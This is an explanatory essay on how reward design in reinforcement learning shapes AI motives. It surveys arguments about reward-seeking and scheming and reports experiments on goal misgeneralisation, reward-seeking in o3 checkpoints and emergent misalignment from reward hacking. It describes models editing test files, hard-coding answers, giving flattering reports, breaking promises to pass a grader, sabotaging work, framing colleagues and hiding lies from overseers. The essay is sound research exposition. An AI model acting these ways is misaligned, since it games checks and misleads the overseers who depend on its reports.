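Rewards for correctness alone are simple, but engineers usually add other terms. Some of these make answers easier to check. R1-Zero, for example, had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could find and grade it. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting answers can by itself change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points. R1-Zero also put markers around its reasoning, which made the reasoning easier for people to read and analyse.

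Engineers have to limit the length of answers because computers can only generate so much text for each one. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of −10 to any answer that hit the limit before it was finished. A wrong answer earned 0, so a model close to the limit did better to guess than to keep thinking. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, argues against giving unfinished answers even a reward of 0, because this treats them as wrong and discourages long reasoning. Its engineers instead reward an unfinished answer with an estimate of how well it was going. They found that training then stayed stable even when a fifth of the answers were cut off.

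Length can also be a product feature. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with three settings for how much it reasons before answering. The engineers produced these settings by training separate versions with different length penalties and limits on the amount of text. Such a penalty is comparable to penalizing a robot for using electricity, since every extra word costs the company money and makes the user wait.

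DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for its successor, R1, the engineers added the proportion of words in the intended language to the reward. When they tested a smaller model without this term, the language mixing got steadily worse. Adding the term kept the model to one language, and it did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in programming. The engineers kept the term because people prefer reasoning they can read.

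This term can have more influence than its size suggests, because the group formula divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers to an easy question are correct and earn 1 each for accuracy. Eight are entirely in English and eight are 98% in English, so their total rewards are 2 and 1.98. The formula turns this difference of 0.02 into advantages of +1 and −1, nearly as wide a gap as the one between right and wrong answers in the earlier example. On questions that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, the extra terms alone determine what it learns.

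### Mixing checks with judges

Companies that train general-purpose models now mostly choose a source of reward for each type of task. StepFun's system is typical:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, code, instructions with checkable constraints | Rule-based checks |
| Science and mathematics | A language model that checks the answer |
| Searching for information | A language model that looks for the right names and facts |
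| Research reports | A language model with a rubric |
| Open-ended requests | A model that compares the answer with a fixed reference answer |

For science and mathematics, the engineers found that checking answers with a language model gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based checker over 450 training steps. For open-ended requests, they reduced the reward for excessively long answers and gave no reward to answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or mixed languages. These fixed rules limit what a policy can gain by impressing the judge, although the rule against invented citations works only if something detects them.

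*DeepSeek-V4* keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, its engineers dropped the kind of reward model they had used for R1, which outputs only a number. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. According to DeepSeek, the judge can use the model's full reasoning ability and needs few human labels. The risk is that a model may overlook its own mistakes when it judges its answers.

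Whether a check or a judge scores an attempt can also change during training. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), software sends each attempt to rule-based checks, to a rubric, or to both. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the attempt instead. This prevents a technical fault from eliminating the reward, but a policy that learned to crash a strict check might get a more lenient judge.

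### Training on what can be checked

Engineers also choose tasks partly because they can be checked automatically. Verma advises readers to "make the task verifiable if you possibly can", and chose most of the tasks in the guide partly because they were verifiable. Lambert and colleagues began with mathematics and precise instructions because these were fairly easy to check. StepFun's engineers limited their science questions to unambiguous ones with a single answer.

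DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained only on reasoning tasks and was weak at writing and general questions, so the engineers added other kinds of training for R1. Mathematics and programming still made up about three quarters of the roughly 800,000 examples they used to teach R1 by imitation. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, up from 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but its score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. The engineers blamed the small gain in software engineering on a shortage of suitable data for reinforcement learning.

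Companies have since worked hard to make more tasks checkable. For software, this means rebuilding a real project so that it runs and its tests work. StepFun's automated system succeeds at this about 40% of the time and has produced 50,000 working environments from more than 15,000 projects. *ReSyn* (2026) generates artificial reasoning tasks together with the programs that check them.

Verifiable rewards increase the supply of training problems fastest where answers were already easy to check. A model can practise on millions of problems with one right answer, but no program can determine which experiment a scientist should run next or whether a piece of advice was wise.

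## Arguments from the form of a reward to the motives of the trained agent

Robots trained on a detector's reports and language models trained on passed tests both get better at earning reward. It is tempting to conclude that they want reward, and the argument for this is short:

1. Training makes behaviour more common when it earns more reward.
2. A trained agent therefore behaves in ways that earn a lot of reward.
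3. An agent that reliably earns a lot of reward is trying to earn it.

Step 1 describes the update rule and is roughly true by design. Step 2 is true only of behaviour the agent tried during training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, December 2025), many language models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Step 3 is the most disputed, since an agent can earn reward without aiming at it.

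### Whether reward becomes the agent's aim

In the simplest update rule, a reward changes the stored numbers H(A) and H(B), and the policy then chooses between A and B using only those numbers. If training and rewards stopped, the agent would keep choosing as before.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward builds habits and values into an agent but generally doesn't become what the agent values most. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that got the trash into the can, including those that processed the trash, the can and the position of the robot's arm. The robot has never acted on a plan to get the button pressed, so training has no such plan to strengthen. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing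 the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

Training selects agents for earning reward, but Turner argues that this need not make reward their aim, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes without generally making that their aim. Selection also can't separate things that always occur together. If a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit, and the exit is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the exit and seeking red objects.

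Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but they assume that the algorithm tries every action in every state. That is possible in a small grid world but infeasible elsewhere. A person who learned this way would end up taking the most rewarding drug on Earth, even if they had to cross the world to get it, whereas real people can avoid this by never trying the drug.

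Shaping fits Turner's view well, because an engineer who rewards a robot for lifting its feet usually does so only to improve its gait. In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay concerned model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model to predict the results of actions.

The writer gwern objects that the argument fails even for those methods, because a policy trained by one of them can itself learn to pursue reward. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two levers. Only one gives a high reward at any time, and which one it is occasionally changes. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after a change, until further training slowly adjusts its weights. A network that receives a record of its past rewards can learn to switch levers after a few low rewards, and can then do so even when its weights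 are frozen.

Probability theory gives the best moment to switch levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance that a swap has just happened is one in a thousand. Each failure is four times as likely on the bad lever. Five failures in a row therefore multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵, or 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not. Training favours a network that switches at about that point, although nothing in the training algorithm represents levers or swaps.

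Gwern's example shows that a policy can follow reward from moment to moment if it receives reward as an input and the source of reward changes often enough during training. It doesn't show that the policy would abandon a task to get reward, because the task in the example is simply to pull the lever that gives reward. Walking robots don't usually receive their reward as an input, but a language model that runs tests and reads the results receives something close to it.

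Other participants in the debate pointed to AlphaZero's look-ahead search and to best-of-n sampling, which both search for reward directly. Engineers wrote this search into the program, so nobody has to infer it from the training.

When language models began to hard-code the expected answers to tests, many people took this as evidence against Turner. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. A model that hard-codes answers meets the specification in an unintended way, whereas a reward optimiser would try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. Turner argued that almost all the observed cases were of the first kind, and cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude changed its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

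Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training and so has no thoughts about it to strengthen. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. This considerably weakens his case for language models, because a large part of the original argument was that the trash robot didn't know about the button.

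Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Turner's prediction would fail only if a model tried to influence the reward signal itself, but the usual sense of "reward-seeking" also includes a model that does whatever it expects a grader to like, against the user's wishes. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI have reported this broader tendency in one of OpenAI's models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find it in an open model.

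### Agents that plan with a learned value function

In agents that plan ahead, reward and motive can differ in another way. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* considers actor–critic systems, which learn a policy and a value function together. The reward function scores only what has already happened, so such an agent uses its value function to judge a plan it has never tried.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person judges that taking it is a bad plan and acts on that judgement. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their reward function to match their value function.

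The same could happen with a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 1 whenever a camera detects a parcel on a shelf. In training, the camera detects a parcel only when one is there, so the value function might assign 1 to shelving a parcel and 0 to taping a photograph of a parcel to the camera. The reward function would give 1 for the photograph, but the robot has no reason to try it. If the robot accidentally covers the camera with a photograph, and each accident moves its estimate of that plan's value a tenth of the way towards the reward, the estimate rises to 0.1 after one accident and 0.65 after ten.

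Byrnes describes a dilemma about how long to let this process continue. If it continues long enough, the agent's values come to match the reward function, including its errors. If it stops early, the values depend on which experiences the agent happened to have, and designers can't easily tell how the agent will judge a new plan. The most dangerous plans are to escape from the laboratory or rewrite the reward function, and the reward function could correct the agent's opinion of such a plan only after the agent had carried it out.

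Byrnes also sees a flaw in almost every published reward function. If a reward depends only on outward behaviour and its results, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from each lie but loses 5 points if caught, and overseers catch one lie in ten. Lying then gains the agent 0.5 points on average, and more if it can tell when nobody is checking.

Byrnes expects agents trained this way to eventually cooperate in public while secretly looking for chances to seize power. He is mainly describing future systems that learn as the human brain does, but he thinks the argument also applies to language models that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. The arithmetic is a good reason to expect undetected lies. It is much harder to predict from the reward whether an agent that learns to tell such lies would go on to seize power, because that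 depends on how the agent generalises.

### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris also start from the fact that training selects for reward, but they ask which motives this would favour. They consider *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result. It gains influence when training reinforces the actions it favours.

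Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. They draw a graph of causes and effects:

- The agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives.
- These two results determine the reward.
- A high reward strengthens the patterns that led to the actions, so those patterns still have influence when the company deploys the agent.
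- Influence in deployment can lead to further results, such as long-term power.

To assess a motive, one works out what an agent with that motive would do in training, then follows the graph to see how much influence the motive would gain.

Suppose a task has ten tests worth 0.1 each, and one of them mistakenly requires a wrong answer. Suppose also that a reward model gives 0.7 to an honest report on the work and 0.9 to a flattering one.

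| What the agent wants | What it does in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers intended | Writes a correct program and an honest report | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 |
| To pass every test | Adds special code for the faulty test, and reports honestly | 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 |
| High reward | Adds special code, and flatters | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Long-term power, which it can get only if deployed | Adds special code, and flatters | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
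| To pass every test and, separately, to please readers | Adds special code, and flatters | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

The reward does not favor any one of the agents that earn 1.9 over the others. An agent with the intended motive earns less only because the reward is flawed. It would also earn the maximum if the developers repaired the test and the reward model scored honest reports higher than dishonest ones.

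An agent that wants high reward is one kind of *fitness-seeker*. Another kind aims directly at keeping its influence. If developers credibly offered a high reward for something harmful, the reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, while the influence-seeker would refuse in order to protect its position.

Mallen and Shlegeris call an agent a *schemer* if it seeks influence as a means to some later goal. Almost any long-term goal could lead an agent to scheme. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants to end factory farming would both try to pass the tests, because both need to be deployed to pursue their goals. Schemers may still earn less than the maximum reward, since one might give up reward for a chance to copy itself to another computer, or mistake a trap set by the developers for a real opportunity.

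A mixture of narrower drives, called a *kludge*, can do as well as a more general motive if each drive covers its own part of the training. If a company uses only a few kinds of reward, such as tests and one reward model, an agent could earn the maximum with a separate drive for each. But if the company keeps adding new kinds, the agent will keep meeting tasks for which it has no suitable drive. Training would then favour a more general motive, if the agent can work out what will be rewarded.

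A motive can also survive training when achieving its goal doesn't cause reward. Suppose an agent wants the reward recorded in a log file to be high. If it can edit the file, it may do so, which earns it nothing in training. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, which also raises the real reward. Whether training reinforces the motive therefore depends on what the agent is able to do.

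The model also implies that process rewards, which score steps rather than results, should make an agent less likely to care about outcomes for their own sake, because they weaken the link between outcomes and reward. But they don't put schemers at any disadvantage, because a schemer would produce good steps for the same reason it would produce good results.

When several motives earn the same reward, other influences determine which one the agent acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris compare these influences to prior probabilities in Bayesian reasoning. There are far more long-term goals than goals close to reward, which favours schemers. Reasoning from a distant goal to the next action takes extra time, which favours narrower drives. Pretraining on human writing, or a clear description of the intended motive, may favour the motives the developers want. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh these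 considerations.

The starting point also matters because training strengthens rare behaviour slowly. Under the simplest update rule, the average change in H(A) is αp(1 − p) times A's advantage in reward, where p is the probability of choosing A. The change is about 25 times smaller when p is 1% than when it is 50%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates such rich-get-richer effects.

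Developers also test their models and change the training if they dislike the results. A test that offers reward for harmful behaviour would expose a reward-seeker, so this process can remove motives that the reward favours. It can also leave schemers that are competent enough to pass the tests.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model is a simplification. An agent punished early for one form of cheating may never try it again, even if a subtler version would be rewarded, so its motives may depend on the order of events in training. The commentator Habryka objected that the model also leaves out reflection, by which a capable AI might examine and revise its motives. Mallen has since written that reflection might be the dominant influence. If so, the model will be least useful for the most capable systems.

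### Rewards that pay for means as well as ends

A shaping reward can favour the wrong motive of wanting a means for its own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that rewarding a means even slightly can make the policy that earns the most reward the worst possible one for the designer.

The example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, where it receives 0 points per step. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small chance ε of reaching a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay, or move to a goal worth M points and then return to the common state.

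With ε at 1% and M at 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the preparatory state forever earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

Suppose the designer wants to encourage preparation and gives 5 points for it instead of subtracting 1. A full round now earns 105 points, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 5 per step, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. Any reward for preparation above 0.99 points has the same effect, even though 0.99 points is less than 1% of the reward for the goal.

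Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem for rewards that mix the designer's true reward with the value of each state, which is the expected future reward from that state under the best policy. With the numbers above, a mixture containing just over 2% value is enough to keep the agent preparing forever. Such a small share is enough because the agent can't return to the goal often but can stay in the preparatory state indefinitely.

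Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because the agent gets no bonus for staying in the preparatory state. A designer can therefore safely hint at the means, but not by repeatedly rewarding the agent for being in that state.

Learned rewards can contain the same error even if nobody adds a hint. When people compare two short clips of an agent, they often prefer the one that leaves it better placed for later. Suppose both clips start in the same state and last one step. A person who thinks ahead compares the values of the two end states, but the standard training method assumes that the person compares only the clips' immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. An agent that maximised this reward in the three-state example would keep preparing for ever.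 With longer clips, the method learns a blend of reward and value.

A 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge appears to show this. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns from transcripts of good treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually extend the time. An AI rewarded for that first step might keep repeating it, since a cured patient would stop coming. Similarly, an agent rewarded for progress towards shutting itself down might keep running to collect more of that reward.

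The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards won't exactly fit their definition of a mixture. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a limited learner may not find. The agent on the ladder could have been seeking reward, seeking the top rung or repeating a habit. The result still bears on motives, because under a reward like this, an agent that wants the means for its own sake earns as much as one that wants reward, and more than one that wants the real goal.

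### Why varied training may favour general motives

Training in one maze with a red exit can't favour reward-seeking over a liking for red objects. Training on thousands of different tasks might, because a liking for red objects won't help an agent fix software, while working out what the grader will accept could help with almost any task.

Suppose an agent is trained with 1,000 updates. If they all take place in one environment, a local habit and a general strategy can each get 1,000 updates' worth of practice. If the engineers spread the updates evenly over 100 environments, each local habit gets only ten. If half the benefit of practising the general strategy carries over between environments, that strategy gets the equivalent of 10 + 990/2, or 505, updates in each environment.

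*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, turns this intuition into a toy model. It divides a language model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The outcome depends on how much more reward the first approach earns, how quickly each approach improves with practice, and how well each carries over to other environments. In simulations, adding environments made reasoning about reward more common, as long as it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the other approach. The rarer such reasoning was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant.

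These results depend on strong assumptions, including that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. Commenters on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks but isn't reward-seeking. They also argued that if reasoning about the grader works only by drawing on skills the model needs anyway, training may not favour it. The toy model is therefore better evidence that variety favours general strategies than that it favours reward-seeking in particular.

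In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more developed framework that formally describes the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers tested it across different training pipelines and models. They want to replace qualitative arguments about which traits will spread with measurable, comparable quantities. These measurements could help settle whether variety favours reward-seeking.

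Engineers are rapidly adding new training tasks to teach general skills, so the effect of task variety matters. Variety puts narrow drives at a disadvantage compared with general strategies such as reward-seeking. But doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it earns as much reward wherever the reward matches the request. Which general motive benefits depends partly on how often the rewards favour something other than the intended behaviour.

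### Situations that would separate the motives

An agent trained with sparse, shaped, learned or verifiable rewards could have any of several motives. A new situation can distinguish between these motives only if the agent understands what has changed since training. For example, a walking robot that knows nothing about its reward can't respond to being told that somebody has altered the reward. The table describes agents that could understand this.

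| Reward in training | New situation | What agents with different motives would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 when a detector reports that a cable is plugged in | The detector now reports success only for a cable held near the port, and a person rewards the robot for leaving the cable alone | Wants the cable connected: plugs it in. Wants a report of success: holds it near the port. Wants reward: leaves it alone |
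| Shaped: points for gold and for winning a game | The agent can win at once or keep collecting gold, and the designers now give the highest reward for losing | Wants to win: wins at once. Wants gold: keeps collecting. Wants reward: loses |
| Learned: a preference model's score | The truth would upset the user, and the preference model now favours answers that ignore the question | Wants to help: tells the truth. Wants to please: reassures the user falsely. Wants a high score: ignores the question |
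| Verifiable: the share of tests that a program passes | One test demands a wrong answer, and the developers now give the highest reward for a program that doesn't run | Wants working software: writes a correct program. Wants to pass tests: adds special code for the faulty one. Wants reward: writes a program that doesn't run |
| Any of these, for an agent that can plan far ahead | The agent believes it can gain lasting power without anybody noticing | Wants only to do the task as intended: carries on with it. Wants long-term power: takes the opportunity |

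## Experiments on the motives that rewards produce

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put agents that play simple video games into situations where different possible motives would lead to different behavior. More recently, researchers have done the same with language models, which have enough information about their own training that researchers can also change what the models believe about the reward.

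### An agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. This sparse reward was correct, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

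Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent kept its skills in the new situation but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

Such an agent still collects many coins, because they often lie in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, meant to show how often an agent would get the coin without aiming for it, got it in 55.50%. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

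The agent could learn to pursue the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going to it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The reward function was the same in all these runs, so the agents' different aims came from the levels they trained on.

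The agent's behaviour could fit either of two aims, running to the right or reaching the wall at the end. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. However, its value function gave the highest estimates just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to those estimates. A single reward had therefore produced a policy that favoured running right and a value function that favoured the wall. An agent that used this value function to plan might have stopped at the wall.

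In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it received a reward only for opening a chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. This result bears on shaping because rewarding a means can teach an agent to want it for its own sake, but here the agent learned to pursue keys without ever being rewarded for collecting them. The researchers suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

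The design of the network and the training algorithm can also influence what an agent aims for. In a maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line, with a reward that gave them no reason to prefer colour to shape. When the researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agents went to the gem 89% of the time.

None of these experiments could reveal reward-seeking, because the agents saw only the game's screen and had no information about how their rewards were calculated.

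### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested language models for reward-seeking by changing the models' beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores their answers in training. The researchers measured how far a model's behaviour followed those beliefs.

The obvious way to test whether a model seeks reward is to put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, and a reward-seeker that reasons this way looks well behaved.

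The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. They described a fictional world and had a language model turn the description into news articles, memos and academic papers, about 4,600 for each belief. They then trained the model under study to predict the text. The documents described what various people and organisations preferred, but not how AI models behaved, because the model might simply have copied that behaviour.

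Early trials showed that changing one belief at a time doesn't work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a helpful model might learn what the grader likes and assume that users like it too.

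They therefore trained two copies of the model on documents in which the grader and the users prefer different code. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The gap in the grader's favour is the first copy's rate of writing comprehensions minus the second's, so rates of 90% and 40% give a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users has a negative gap.

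The researchers used three choices of coding style that have no right answer. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which was a control that models were unlikely to care about.

To test the method, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. The grader-pleasing copy, for example, had an 81-point gap favouring the grader over users. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this copy had learned its role less thoroughly, and the original model had already favoured the grader. A change in a model's gap is therefore better evidence than its size at any one time.

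### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They needed 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions, or 144 models in all.

The researchers measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks. Ten of these involved ethical conflicts, such as pressure to falsify a report, but only the code's style counted. On average, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the other three authorities between the first and last checkpoints. In all three comparisons, the estimated probability of a real increase was almost 100%. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

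Results for individual sets were more mixed. On one set of ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was 17%. On the ten sets that involved conflicts like the falsified report, the probability of growth was above 95% in 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed an editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor would unlock the tool only if the model promised never to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

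| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers usually compare rates using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a change of a few percentage points means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. On this scale, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise almost as often before it learned from the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that they taught an honest model to lie. The opposite documents caused the larger change. They made the model keep its promise most of the time, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the two sets was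 also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying figures in a report to a regulator.

### Other explanations for the trend

Later checkpoints might simply have made more use of the documents, which they mentioned more often in their reasoning. On the ten sets of tasks with ethical conflicts, the share of answers that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11% among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference. The grader's influence still grew relative to each of the other authorities, with a probability of at least 99.7% in each comparison. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, so the check used very little early data.

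Other explanations fit less well. All the checkpoints could accurately answer direct questions about the documents. The trend persisted among answers with reasoning of similar length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for all four authorities.

One explanation the researchers haven't ruled out is that graders are more closely associated with programming than users or company leaders are, and that coding tasks might have triggered this association more strongly as o3 became a better programmer. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing a conflict between the grader and Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they haven't done this yet. The ethical scenarios make the explanation less likely, though they also involved writing code.

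The trend also comes from a single training run. Other runs with verifiable rewards may not have the same effect, since vigji's test of the open model Olmo found no reward-seeking.

### The effect of learning to reward-hack

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The reward depended on passing unit tests, and nothing checked how the models passed them, so both learned to edit the test files.

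| Model | Average gap in the grader's favour before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions and loops on short Python problems, averaged over the grader's three rivals. Each is the difference between two copies of a model, so 86 doesn't mean the model sought reward in 86% of its answers.

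The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of doing so can't easily explain why the models also changed their coding style to suit the grader. It is less clear which part of the training produced the broader tendency. The experiment compared models with and without the extra reinforcement learning, so training for equally long on tests that the models couldn't edit might also have increased the gap. Kimi's small change is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and Kimi comes from another company.

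### Wanting reward or deferring to the grader

A model could follow the grader's preferences without wanting reward. It might treat the grader as the authority on good code, much as a journalist follows a newspaper's style guide without expecting a bonus. The documents describe what the grader rewards, but they also present it as one of several bodies with opinions about code, so a model that wants reward and one that defers to the grader would be expected to choose the same quotation marks.

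A general deference to authority doesn't explain the results well. If training had made o3 more obedient to any authority it read about, there would be no obvious reason for its obedience to the grader to rise more than its obedience to the others. OpenAI's leadership also seems a more natural authority to obey than the grader, especially since the documents describe the leadership's preferences as strict company policy.

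The promise test is further evidence against deference. In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It reasoned that an honest report of failure would not pass the unit tests, so it made the promise and broke it. This looks much more like planning for a score than respecting a standard. However, the researchers picked the transcript as an illustration, so it can't show how often the model reasoned this way.

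The model might still be deferring to the grader in particular, since reinforcement learning could teach it that the grader defines success without making it care about reward. Researchers could test this by adding documents in which the grader still has strong preferences but nobody uses its scores to train or select models any more. A model that wants reward would have little reason to follow such a grader, while a deferential one would probably still follow it.

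Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Their tests also don't show reward optimisation in Turner's narrower sense, because a model that chooses single quotes or breaks a promise isn't trying to overwrite its reward function.

Some evidence also comes from a model's internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to hack. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So at least one advanced model represents its grader and uses that representation when it acts, though a deferential model might do the same.

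### What spread from reward hacking

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether learning to cheat on tests changes a model more broadly. They trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own products, and rewarded it for passing tests. The tests had known flaws that the model could exploit, and the researchers had told it about these flaws, either in the prompt or through invented documents.

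After the model learned to hack the tests, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage work, although training had not directly rewarded any of this behavior.

The most informative comparison changed the instructions but kept the reward the same. When the prompt described the hack as acceptable, the model still learned to use it but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, as only a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

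The behavioural selection model offers a plausible explanation, since an obedient model can earn the full reward only if the developers permit the hack. Alternatively, the model may have learned from its own cheating what sort of character it was meant to be, and permission may have made the cheating look innocent. The comparison shows that the same reward for the same action can have very different effects on a model's other behaviour, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

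In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. They gave a model 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning in the right format. A successful hack therefore earned the same 5 points as a real solution, while a properly formatted failure earned 1. One hack ended the program early with a code that signals success, and another changed the test report to "passed".

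As a control, which the experiments on Redwood's models lacked, they also trained some copies of each model with the same reinforcement learning on the same problems, but with the hacks disabled. They could then attribute any extra misbehaviour in the other copies to the exploitable reward rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

The results were much less consistent than Anthropic's. The table shows the models that learned about the hacks from documents and then used those hacks in training. The first column of figures averages six tests of misbehaviour. The second gives the results of the test that contributed most to that average, in which a model could frame a colleague.

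| Model | Average misbehaviour | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
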